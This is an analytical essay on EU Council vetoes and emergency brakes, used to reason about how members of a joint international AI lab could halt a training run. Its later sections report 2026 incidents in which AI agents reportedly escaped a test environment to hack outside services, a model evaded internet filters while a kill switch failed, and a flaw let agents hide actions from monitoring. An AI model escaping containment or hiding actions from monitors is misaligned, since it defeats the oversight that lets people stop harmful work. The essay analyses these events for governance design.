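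Ordinary bargaining may already protect minorities enough, because ministers who prefer broad agreement would make concessions to a lone opponent even in fields that have no brake.

Finally, the devices may do nothing. Governments that gave up a veto may have demanded them to reassure voters, then forgotten about them.

### Why a count of uses is not enough

A researcher who counts no uses in ten years cannot tell whether everyone fears the brake or everyone ignores it. The evidence that would separate the explanations lies in how drafts change and what negotiators remember:

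- **Threats:** a lone opponent would win larger changes in fields that have a brake than in similar fields that do not.
- **Cost:** ministers who lost a vote would remember considering the brake and deciding against it.
- **Ordinary bargaining:** a lone opponent would win much the same changes with or without a brake.
- **No effect:** negotiators would not have thought about the brake at all.

Two comparisons within EU law could help show whether these devices change what the Council decides. The criminal law brakes do not cover rules that oblige courts to carry out each other's decisions, so a researcher could compare how much the Council changed drafts when one state objected, with and without a brake available. The trigger for the Ioannina mechanism also fell from ten states to eight in April 2017. If the mechanism matters, groups of eight or nine opponents should have obtained longer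 talks after that date. No known study has made either comparison, and neither would detect proposals that the Commission never made because it expected opposition.

### What the voting records contain

Researchers have mostly studied the Council's published votes. The share of votes in which no state voted against, almost 83% in the data of von Ondarza and Stürzer, barely changed when the UK left, rising from 82% to 85%. But it moved in different directions across policy areas:

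| Policy area | Votes with no state against, before the UK left | From then until September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 85% | 93% |
| Institutional affairs | 67% | 100% |
| Justice and home affairs | 80% | 70% |
| Environment | 70% | 58% |

The UK lost 16% of the votes held while it was a member. Since it left, Hungary has lost most often, though less often than the UK did. Von Ondarza and Stürzer found no group of states that regularly loses across many subjects. Germany and France lost a public vote together for the first time in March 2024, over a directive on people who work through online platforms.

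They also found no vote in which Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia were all outvoted, and infer from this that talks continue when all four reject a proposal. The four have roughly 14% of the EU's population, too little to trigger the Ioannina mechanism. If the inference is right, the Council already gives a smaller group the extra discussion that the mechanism would guarantee to a larger one. The finding supports the view that ordinary bargaining protects minorities, although the four may have found enough allies to block the proposals they all disliked.

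More recent figures suggest that agreement has become harder. EUmatrix's *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels* examined more than 1,700 decisions from July 2009 to March 2025 and found that the share ministers adopted unanimously fell from over 70% in 2020–22 to below 60%. An update with data to the end of 2025, *EU Council* (2026), also describes a decline and names Hungary as the main outlier. EUmatrix is a consultancy that sells analysis of how governments will vote, so it has some incentive to describe the Council as hard to predict.

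Laszlo (2025), in a master's thesis on 784 legislative acts, found that the habit of consensus largely survived the crises of 2015 to 2023. He also found that eastern states increasingly worked together to try to form a blocking minority. The period he studied ends before most of the decline that EUmatrix reports, so both findings may be right.

All these figures leave out drafts that opponents have blocked. The Council holds a formal vote only when it is sure the proposal will pass, as Haege points out in *Gridlock in EU Council Negotiations*. According to *Documentation European Union Council Monitor*, by Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues, the database behind von Ondarza and Stürzer's study had grown to 1,635 votes by July 2025. It covers votes on the final compromise, but not those on sanctions or on the Council's negotiating position. If a government wins an exemption and later votes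 for the law, the database contains only its vote in favour.

The consensus rate also treats abstentions as agreement, although they count against a proposal. Haege has traced the Council's internal documents for every legislative proposal from 2004 to 2025 to identify those that got stuck. This tracing comes closer to the evidence needed to judge whether the devices change drafts.

### Why ministers who are losing vote in favour

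For *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to present day*, Novak conducted about sixty interviews between 2006 and 2010 with people who worked in the Council, and compared the votes of 1988 and 2008. In 1988, governments recorded votes against or abstentions on 34 of about 320 acts that allowed a qualified majority. In about a dozen other cases, the minutes recorded only that the Council had decided "by qualified majority", which meant that the opponents did not want to be named. Including these cases, governments contested about 14% of the acts in 1988, compared with 15% (30 of 200) in 2008.

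The interviews suggest that many of the remaining governments also disagreed with the text but did not record it. Once the presidency tells the ambassadors that it has a majority, it writes to the national delegations and asks any that want to vote against or abstain to reply by a certain date. It counts silence as approval. A minister who is going to lose has several reasons not to reply:

- The other governments and the Commission may regard an open vote against as a lack of respect for their work, and the minister will soon have to negotiate with them again.
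- The minister's own country will eventually hold the presidency and need cooperation.
- Journalists at home may treat a lost vote as a failure.
- Political opponents may use the minister's vote to resist the law when the government has to apply it.

Ministers from Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden have less freedom to do this because their parliaments supervise how they vote. France usually accepts a compromise early to avoid losing, while German ministers sometimes welcome a recorded defeat because it shows the federal states that they resisted. The number of votes a country loses is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

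A minister who pulls a brake must do the opposite, drawing attention to her country's isolation and taking the dispute to 27 national leaders. Novak's findings therefore make it plausible that ministers rarely use brakes because doing so would hurt them politically. But her interviews ended soon after the Lisbon Treaty took effect in December 2009, so they cannot show how negotiators came to think about the treaty's brakes.

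She also found that presidencies make small concessions to help the losers accept the result, but generally press ahead without their agreement. They usually hold back only when a large state refuses to be outvoted or when a text threatens a state's vital interest. The second exception closely resembles the Luxembourg compromise, but a government can benefit from this exception without invoking the compromise.

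### The shadow of the veto and the shadow of the vote

In 1991, the legal scholar Joseph Weiler coined two phrases for how a voting rule can affect talks even when nobody applies it. Ministers negotiate in the "shadow of the veto" when they know that any of them might stop the decision, and in the "shadow of the vote" when they know that a majority might outvote them.

Suppose 26 governments want police to let suspects call a lawyer within six hours, and one wants to keep the limit at 24 hours. If that government has a veto, the others may have to offer it a limit close to 24 hours, or an exemption. If they can outvote it, it may accept 12 hours because it would otherwise get six. Ministers might record unanimous agreement in both cases, but the police would have to follow very different rules.

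In *Not dead yet. Revisiting the ‘Luxembourg Veto’ and its Foundations*, Reestman and Beukers argue that since 1987 governments have negotiated knowing that both a vote and a veto are possible. A majority can usually outvote one state, but other states might help that state block the decision.

Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote* (1999) tested whether the Luxembourg compromise had made majority voting meaningless. If every state had a veto in practice, proposals that legally needed only a majority should have taken about as long as those that needed unanimity. Golub measured the time from proposal to adoption for 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. He used event history analysis, which can include proposals that are still pending, unlike a simple average of completed cases. He also allowed for the entry of new members, the backlog of proposals and the role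 of the European Parliament.

From 1974 to 1979, proposals under majority voting took 74% less time than comparable ones under unanimity. The Council's median time to adopt a directive also fell, from 1,177 days for those proposed in 1974 to 236 days for those proposed in 1978. Golub concluded that ministers had used majority voting widely in the 1970s and that scholars had greatly exaggerated the effects of the compromise.

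The advantage almost disappeared for proposals made from 1979, for which majority voting cut decision time by only 13%. Golub attributes this to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that year and threatened to obstruct decisions until the UK's budget contribution fell. But his variable for her marks every proposal from 1979 onwards, so it would also pick up the effect of anything else that changed that year. If Thatcher was the cause, the result suggests that a determined government could make majority decisions almost as slow as unanimous ones. That fits the idea of a shadow of the veto fairly well, although Golub's figures for the 1970s count against it.

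He also suggests that a "veto culture" emerged after 1993, when majority decisions seemed to slow again. The evidence for this is weaker, since the effect was marginally significant in one of his three statistical models and not significant in the other two. The Parliament's growing role had a much clearer effect. A 1987 procedure that gave it a second reading increased decision time by 147% compared with simple consultation, and the stronger 1993 procedure increased it by 174%.

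Golub acknowledges that he did not measure how important each directive was. Majority voting may have been faster partly because it applied to easier subjects, and it might have been faster still without the compromise. He also left out regulations, which the Council used to set farm prices, the subject of the 1982 and 1985 disputes. His data begin after the late 1960s, when France had just won the compromise. His results are strong evidence that the compromise did not paralyse ordinary lawmaking in the 1970s, but they don't show whether it blocked a few of the decisions governments cared about most.

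### Which explanation fits which device?

Ordinary bargaining best explains why the Ioannina mechanism is so rarely used. Reestman and Beukers consider it "of little relevance in decision-making practice", because presidencies already try to accommodate every government. The opponents of the Mercosur agreement, for example, won their concessions without using it.

The political damage from using a brake seems more important for the criminal law brakes. Belgium had good grounds to use one against the directive on access to a lawyer, but it settled for limited changes and abstained.

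The social security brake is the most likely to have changed drafts without anyone noticing, because a state can easily justify using it and it works almost like an ordinary veto. The Commission and other governments would have good reason to avoid provoking a state that could use it. But this is an inference from the rule rather than from evidence about the drafts.

The foreign policy brake probably has little effect at present, because the Council takes few decisions that the brake could stop. The Luxembourg compromise provides the best evidence that an unused device still matters, since the people Novak interviewed described presidencies making an exception for vital interests. But presidencies may make this exception because they will need the unhappy government later, not because they fear that its allies will help it block the text.

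### The refugee relocation decision of 2015

In September 2015 the EU was trying to move 160,000 refugees from Italy and Greece to other member states. Governments disagreed about whether the EU could oblige a country to accept them. The Council could decide by qualified majority, and none of the emergency brakes covers asylum.

Hungary and Slovakia tried to send the matter to the European Council, where their own leaders would have had to agree. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said that only a summit should decide something as sensitive as how many people a country must accept. The other governments refused. On 22 September the interior and justice ministers adopted the decision by majority vote, which surprised many observers. Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Romania voted against it, and Finland abstained. The four opposing states had less than a tenth of the EU's population,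 far too little to use the Ioannina mechanism.

Reestman and Beukers suggest that none of the four appealed to the Luxembourg veto partly because they had joined the EU long after governments used it most, so it was probably not part of how their politicians thought. The four also had no reciprocal arrangement with France or the UK to rely on.

After the vote, Luxembourg's foreign minister, Jean Asselborn, said he was convinced the losing states would comply. Fico said Slovakia would not apply mandatory quotas while he was prime minister. The Czech interior minister, Milan Chovanec, tweeted that people would soon discover the emperor had no clothes. The Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, held a referendum to seek support for his refusal.

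Hungary and Slovakia also asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision. Slovakia's first argument was that ministers had gone beyond the guidelines set by the European Council. The Court dismissed both cases in September 2017, so the majority had acted lawfully. But the scheme expired the same month, well short of its target. Reestman and Beukers had written early that year that hardly any member state was carrying it out. In April 2020, too late to help anyone waiting for relocation, the Court held that Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic had broken EU law by refusing to take part.

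Some leaders had changed their approach long before these judgments. After a summit in Bratislava in September 2016, German Chancellor Angela Merkel seemed to back away from mandatory relocation. The Belgian prime minister, Charles Michel, thought that leaders had realised they could not impose a decision on a colleague who was unable to defend it in parliament.

### Does the EU avoid outvoting states it depends on?

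Reestman and Beukers conclude from this episode that the EU "simply cannot afford to outvote" a state that fundamentally opposes a decision and is unwilling or unable to carry it out. Their reason is that the EU depends on national governments to carry out its laws and can do little more than fine one that refuses.

Reestman and Beukers find a similar limit in the euro crisis. Governments probably could have created a rescue fund under existing EU law, but they chose a separate treaty that each country had to ratify. National parliaments would not have accepted such large financial risks on the basis of a majority vote in Brussels. Reestman and Beukers admit that federal states also depend on regional authorities. Belgium, Germany and Spain can compel an unwilling region to obey in some circumstances, but seldom or never do so. National governments generally have more political authority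 to fall back on than the EU does.

The relocation scheme is weaker evidence for their argument than it first appears. It also failed because the "hotspots", the centres in Italy and Greece where officials were supposed to register new arrivals and select people for relocation, did not work as planned. Compliance with EU asylum law was already poor, and the Commission had not enforced it strictly. The four outvoted states would have taken only a small share of the refugees, so their refusal cannot explain why most of the scheme's supporters did so little. Poland voted for the decision but did not apply it after a change of government. Open defiance by Hungary and Slovakia may have made other governments less willing to act, but the hotspots would still have had the same problems if those two countries had consented.

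The EU has also continued to outvote states on migration. It passed a reform of its asylum system after the Council adopted its position by majority, despite strong opposition from Hungary. Poland and Hungary repeatedly tried to move the reform to the European Council, but the other governments refused. According to von Ondarza and Stürzer, the two countries retaliated by spending several months blocking the European Council's conclusions on migration, which needed their consent. Michel, who by then presided over the European Council, issued some of the text in his own name.

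The phase-out of Russian oil and gas will be a better test of whether outvoted states comply. Euronews reported in December 2025 that the Commission chose a law that needs only a qualified majority because it expected Hungary and Slovakia to veto sanctions. The ban will work only if both countries stop their own imports. Péter Magyar, who defeated Orbán in April 2026, has said that Hungary will keep buying Russian energy. He also opposes the migration reform, according to Euronews, so Hungary may still refuse to comply despite the change of government.

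The EU depends on different states for different decisions. It needed Belgium's cooperation to lend Ukraine the frozen Russian assets, and it dropped the plan when Belgium objected. Belgium's objection also carried weight because the European Council works by consensus. Ministers could safely outvote Hungary and Slovakia on keeping the same assets frozen, because neither country held enough of the money to undermine the freeze by releasing it.

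## What would a halt right in a joint AI lab have to stop, and how fast?

Most of the EU's mechanisms stop ministers from adopting a text, and the old law stays in force in the meantime. A member of a joint AI lab would instead need to stop a computation that may already be running on thousands of chips in several countries.

No joint AI lab of this kind is known to exist. The EU is setting up the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), and the Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, thinks a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of a larger joint lab. The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. For now, rules on voting and stopping exist only in proposals, and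 most of these are vague about stopping.

### Who could order a stop under the existing proposals?

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to train the most advanced models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. They argued that checking a model after training is too late, because it may improve rapidly during training. The lab would therefore need constant oversight and a way to abort training if a model showed signs of dangerous capabilities. If the lab could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. They proposed no voting rule and did not say who would judge the signs of danger or order a stop.

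*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes a European lab that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years and could include the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Each member state would have one representative on a board, and votes could depend partly on how much each state had invested. Major decisions would require a weighted supermajority, though the paper does not suggest a percentage. The board would approve significant decisions to scale up the lab's work or share its results, so its members could refuse a much larger training run before it began.

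A member would have less influence over a run already in progress. The lab's executive director would control daily operations and report to the board every quarter. Under the board's proposed powers, no single state could stop a run. If a government learned something alarming between reports, it would have to persuade the director to act or enough other members to replace the director.

Forethought, a research organisation, sets out the most exact voting rules in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It presents them as a best guess and expects many of the details to be wrong. It models the project on Intelsat, an international organisation that governments founded to build and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends this model because AGI, like satellite communications,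 would probably have mainly commercial uses.

The proposed lab would have nine founders: the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow ownership:

- The United States would own 52%.
- The other eight founders would own 15% between them.
- Countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves would receive 10%.
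- Later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares too, but could not vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include what principles the AI must follow, when to deploy a model and when to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

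The draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out the second condition, the agreement of six founders. If the founders were the only voters at first, the United States would have 52 of the 67 percentage points in use, or 78%, so without that condition it could take even major decisions alone.

Neither the proposal nor the draft treaty lists starting or halting a training run as a major decision. A halt would therefore presumably be an ordinary decision, and the United States could order or refuse it alone. The members would have to approve a responsible scaling policy by a two-thirds majority. They could write stopping conditions into it, but Forethought doesn't specify what the policy would contain.

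The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the lab's data centres, which could give the smaller founders another way to stop a run. Forethought included the switches in case the United States seized the data centres after creating AGI, rather than to settle disputes about training. It does not specify whether one leader could use a switch alone, whether that would shut down every site, or who could turn the machines back on. If one leader could act alone, Canada could physically halt a run without having the legal right to do so.

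Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also recommends that the first arrangement be temporary, with permanent rules to follow. Members could then correct a halt right that proved too weak or too easy to abuse.

### Four things a member might want to halt

A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces a model or trains it further. A government worried about a model could try to intervene before, during or after the run. A halt at one stage does not stop other activities.

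| What a member halts | Immediate effect | What the lab can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The start of a run | The computation never begins | Use and improve its existing models |
| A run in progress | Training stops partway | Use the partly trained model |
| Use of a model inside the lab | Staff and automated systems can't run it | Keep the model and use it later |
| The release of a model | Customers and the public don't get it | Train it further and use it internally |

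With good reason, Forethought's rules require the broadest agreement for deployment and publication of weights. A lab can withdraw a model it offers only through its own servers, but once it has published the weights, nobody can recall every copy.

Some models can do harm well before release. In reinforcement learning, a common method in the later stages of training, a model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces the behaviour that scores well. These tasks may involve running code or using other software, so the model can already act on other systems during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training. A member that could block only the release would have no control over what a model does during training.

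### What companies halted in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Agents are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards because it expected the agents to stay inside the test environment, but they used a software flaw to reach the internet.

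The attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Even an instant halt on 20 July would have come a week after the attack ended.

OpenAI's next steps affected three of the four stages. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused its use of frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run too, until 28 August according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

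Anthropic, a rival company whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, halted external evaluations of the models' hacking abilities from 23 July. It also paused some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

By August, OpenAI had set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a probable breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are called in and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The whole process should take about an hour at most.

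On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which cites OpenAI's incident report, also describes a failed kill switch. More monitoring alone would not have fixed the shutdown failure, since the alarm had worked.

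OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had also suspended internal use of these models and has since resumed it. OpenAI now trains them without internet access and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate.

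OpenAI kept some AI work going during the September pause. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and before training resumed, it fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI could not have run this test if a state had ordered every advanced model switched off.

These episodes are useful evidence about timing, but they do not test a halt among states. Each company decided about its own systems and restarted when satisfied, without needing a partner's vote. No shareholder government accused another of stopping work for commercial advantage, and the staff who received the order had only one employer to obey.

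Outsiders also had difficulty checking the result. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI claimed to have fixed the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified this. A government that halted a joint lab over such a flaw would probably refuse to let work resume on the lab's word alone.

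### What a pause costs

A lab can stop a training run without losing much work, because it regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights and the other information needed to resume training from the same point. If the lab saved one every hour, a sudden shutdown would lose at most an hour of computation. Once engineers had fixed whatever caused the halt, they could load the last checkpoint and continue.

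A checkpoint is also a usable model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it or train it further elsewhere. If Germany stopped a training run but the lab's staff could still open the latest checkpoint, they could be running the suspicious model again the same day.

The main cost of a pause is the time for which expensive equipment stands idle. Prices in Petropoulos and colleagues allow a rough estimate. They write that €400 million could buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or €80,000 each, and that private companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. A joint lab with 100,000 such chips would have spent €8 billion on them. If the chips stay useful for four years, each day they stand idle wastes about €5.5 million:

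| Length of the halt | Value of the idle chips |
|---|---|
| One hour | €0.2 million |
| One day | €5.5 million |
| Two weeks | €77 million |
| Four months | €667 million |

These figures leave out staff, electricity and buildings. But a lab would rarely leave all its chips idle, since it could use them for other models or for safety tests, as OpenAI did. OpenAI has not published the cost of its pauses, but it says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

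Delay may matter more to governments than the money, because a competitor outside the lab could catch up in four months. Partly for this reason, Forethought wants the joint lab to be well ahead of all others, and thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be "hugely valuable". Its draft treaty would bar members from training models above a certain size elsewhere without the lab's approval. This would make a halt less likely to help a rival member, but the rule would not bind countries that had not joined.

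### What a halt right would need

A member that wanted to stop dangerous work in time would need a right that met four requirements:

1. **Speed.** The lab would have to stop within minutes or hours of a warning, before the members had debated it. National leaders, who get four months to discuss a draft law after an EU emergency brake, could not make the first decision. Each member would need technical staff with access to live monitoring and the authority to order a halt. The monitoring itself would be expensive: OpenAI estimates that its system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

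2. **Reach over work in progress.** The order would have to cover runs that the members had already approved, use of the model inside the lab and every checkpoint. It would also have to specify what could continue, such as tests of the lab's defences. Otherwise staff would have to guess during an emergency, and the member that wanted the halt might disagree with their guess.

3. **Control of the hardware.** Under Forethought's plan, half of the computing power would be in the United States. If Germany's switch worked only on German territory, the operator might be able to load the last checkpoint and continue on the remaining chips, more slowly. Forethought would also encrypt the weights, divide them among the founders and require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt them. That would help to secure a stored model after a halt, but it would not stop a run in which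 the chips were already using the weights. Each member would therefore need a switch that worked at every site, or reliable partners at the sites it could not reach. The lab would also have to test the switches regularly, given what happened at OpenAI in September.

4. **A rule for when the halt expires.** If the run resumes automatically after, say, 72 hours, the objecting state has to win support for a longer halt. If the run stays stopped until the members vote to restart it, the states that want to continue have to win the vote. Under Forethought's rule for ordinary decisions, the United States could restart a run alone. If a restart counted as a major decision, it would need at least five other founders, and any four founders could keep the run stopped. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before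 continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A joint lab could apply this to restarts, but its members would still have to decide who judges whether the documentation is good enough, and whether a state that loses the argument can order another halt the next day.

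## Where do the EU devices fail as models for halting AI training?

Suppose nine states run a joint AI lab. Each has one vote, and every decision needs five votes. All the lab's computers are in one member state, the host. On day 0 the members approve a training run that will last 120 days. On day 60 another member, the objector, receives logs from its on-site specialist that seem to show the model trying to get past the filter that keeps it off the internet. The logs worry two more members. The other six, including the host, think they show an ordinary software fault.

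A motion to pause the run would get only three of the five votes it needs, so the objector might try to stop it with one of the EU's devices instead. No known published study examines how these devices would work in an AI lab, and the nearest comparisons concern other institutions. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that the earliest organisations required unanimity. International technical unions later adopted majority voting, partly because their scope was narrow enough for states to give up their vetoes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws lessons for AI from vetoes in nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls. Every conclusion here about the nine-member lab is therefore an inference from the EU rules, untested on a real training run.

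### Five devices on day 60

Suppose the objector invokes the Luxembourg veto and two of the six agree to abstain. With the three worried members, that makes five states that won't vote in favour, enough to have defeated the run on day 0. But on day 60 there is no proposal left to defeat, and a motion to pause still has only three votes, so the computation continues until day 120.

An Ioannina rule would let opponents demand more talks once they had 55% of the votes needed to block a decision. Blocking takes five members, and 55% of five is 2.75, so the three worried members would qualify. The EU rule applies only when the Council is about to adopt a decision, so the lab would have to extend it to work already under way. Even then, training could continue during the talks. The 1995 talks over farm aid took about a day, but the EU's only limit is a "reasonable time". If the lab's talks lasted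 two months, the training run would finish first.

The incentives are also reversed. In the Council, the majority has to wait for the law it wants while the talks continue, which gives it a reason to offer concessions. In the lab, training continues during the talks, so each day brings the majority closer to a finished model. The lab could correct this by pausing training during the talks, but three members could then extend the pause by prolonging the talks. The lab would therefore need a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes.

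The four-month brake suspends a draft, and on day 60 there is no draft to suspend. The objector could have delayed the start by using the brake before day 0, but using it on day 60 has no effect, and the run again finishes on day 120.

The members could rewrite the brake so that it suspended the computation itself. The run would then stop on day 60, and the nine leaders could restart it only by consensus, which would require the objector's agreement. If they still disagreed after four months, around day 180, the result would depend on which EU brake the lab had copied:

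- **Criminal law:** nine of the EU's 27 members may go ahead, which is a third. In the lab, three members could restart the run and finish it around day 240.
- **Social security:** the proposal fails. The run would be over, and the members would have to approve a new one.

With constructive abstention, the objector formally declares that it is standing aside and withdraws its money and staff. The other eight members continue, and the run finishes on day 120. The objector also must not impede them, so it could not, for example, forbid its companies to supply spare parts for the data centre. Three such declarations on day 0, from a third of the members, might have defeated the approval, but they cannot stop a run that the members have already approved.

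Enhanced cooperation would help the eight rather than the objector. They would need it only if the objector could halt the run and did so on day 60. The states that created the European Public Prosecutor's Office received authorisation 48 days after they asked for a referral. If the eight took as long, they could restart the run on day 108 and finish it on day 168, so the objector would have delayed it by seven weeks.

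### When a majority wants to pause

The devices can also protect a training run from the members who want to stop it. Suppose the two undecided states look at the logs again on day 60 and change their minds, so that five members would now vote for a pause and four against.

| Device | Who could use it against the pause | Effect on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg veto | An opponent that persuades one of the five to abstain | The motion fails with four votes, and the run finishes on day 120 |
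| Ioannina rule | Three of the four opponents | The run stops only after the talks, which may be a day later or too late |
| Four-month brake | Any one opponent | The vote has to wait until about day 180, and the run finishes on day 120 |
| Constructive abstention | The host | The host need not apply the pause but must not impede it, so its duty to switch off the machines is unclear |
| Enhanced cooperation | At least three opponents | The joint run stops, but the opponents can continue it themselves from a saved copy |

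Of the three devices, the emergency brake would have the worst effect. If the lab copied the EU's rule word for word to make training safer, a single government could keep a dangerous run going until it finished.

A draft treaty on AI has a similar weakness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is meant to restrict AI development, not to run a lab. It would let a technical body make rapid decisions, but any member of the Executive Council could veto them. If the nine-member lab adopted this rule and its technical staff paused the run on day 60, one government that wanted the model could end the pause.

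The obvious remedy is to let members use these devices only against decisions to start, continue or expand a run, but some decisions would both expand a run and make it safer. For example, the lab might propose to move the model to a more secure network and give it more chips there. A member that feared the extra chips would call this an expansion, the others would call it a safety measure, and somebody would have to decide whether the member could use the device.

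### A run in progress is existing policy

Most of these failures occur because the EU's devices preserve whatever is already in place, which in the lab is a training run in progress. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues that the effect of any voting rule depends on what happens when members fail to agree, which he calls the "default condition". If states fail to agree before they set up a joint policy, each remains free to act alone, but once the policy is running, it continues until they agree to change it. Under unanimity, a single member that prefers the existing policy can block any change.

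His main example is the common agricultural policy. Governments guaranteed farmers prices well above world market levels, so farmers produced more than they could sell and the Community bought the rest. The cost rose from almost 12 billion ECU (the Community's unit of account) in 1980 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Germany was one of the largest net contributors and had underestimated the cost. By the time it realised this, it could change the system only with everyone's agreement.

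The lab decides by five votes rather than unanimously, so the trap is less severe. But the three worried members still need two more votes to change course, while supporters of the run don't have to do anything.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that vetoes in other fields work at specific decision points. Non-proliferation rules, for example, restrict enriching uranium but not studying its chemistry. The nine-member lab has only one decision point in 120 days, and it comes before anyone has evidence about the model.

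The best reply is to require more decisions on whether the run continues. Suppose the approval expires every 30 days and the run continues only if five members renew it. On day 60, the three worried members vote against renewal, the two undecided ones abstain and the other four vote in favour. The run stops that day, although the same split would have defeated a motion to pause it. Any five members can restart it later.

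Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes something similar for a project that the US government might run. A board of technical experts would have to approve each stage by a supermajority:

- before the main training run begins
- after it ends, before further training
- before staff use the model inside the project
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

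A larger supermajority would protect smaller minorities. If the nine-member lab required seven votes to continue, the three worried members could stop the run without help. If it required all nine, the objector could do so alone. But none of these four checkpoints falls in the middle of the main run, so the lab would need another one for day 60, based on the date or the computing power used so far.

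Automatic expiry also helps when governments are reluctant to use a brake. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Governments have different motives from passengers, but none is known to have used an EU emergency brake. If approval for a training run expires automatically, no government has to be the one that stopped it, and those that want to continue have to say so.

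Renewal alone is too slow. If the evidence arrives on day 61, the run can continue until day 90. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore also let any member of the technical staff halt a run immediately. That person might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. She acknowledges that somebody could use this power for sabotage, but thinks requiring approval after an hour would limit the damage. The risk seems greater in a lab with staff from nine countries, since a government might tell one of its nationals to halt a run for commercial reasons.

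### What happened when EU approvals expired

The EU's economic sanctions against Russia date from 2014. Until this year, they lapsed every six months unless all member states renewed them, which makes them the closest European test of an approval that expires. Viktor Orbán repeatedly threatened to block a renewal but always backed down, according to Ukrinform's *EU backs indefinite freeze of Russian assets*. Tageblatt's *EU verlängert Russland-Sanktionen erstmals um zwölf Monate* (2026) describes the six-monthly vote as an opportunity for blackmail.

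Governments lengthened the renewal interval once they could. On 18 June 2026, two months after Orbán lost the Hungarian election, national leaders agreed to extend the sanctions for twelve months instead of six, as Agence Europe's *At twenty-seven, Europeans decide to extend economic sanctions against Russia* (2026) reported. The Council then renewed them until 31 July 2027.

They had already gone further with the Russian central bank's assets by ending the need for renewals. Kreilinger warns that states that opposed this change may retaliate by vetoing other decisions. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the change should not become a precedent.

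Both changes suggest how a renewal rule in a lab might weaken. A member could threaten to withhold its vote unless its own researchers got more computing time. The others would have a good reason to review the run every 60 days instead of every 30, or to drop the reviews. With a five-vote rule, one state could rarely make such a threat work alone. But the same five votes could abolish the reviews, unless the members had made changing the rule harder than renewing the run.

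### Danger that crosses borders

Standing aside works when a government objects to taking part, as Austria, Ireland and Malta did over arming Ukraine. It doesn't protect a government in the joint lab that is worried about what the model might do. If the model gets onto the internet, it can break into hospital computers in that government's country as easily as in the host's.

Hugging Face was in a similar position in July 2026, because it had no part in the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. Perez notes that its staff detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. A state that stood aside from the joint run would at least know the run existed, but it would also need to rely on its own defences.

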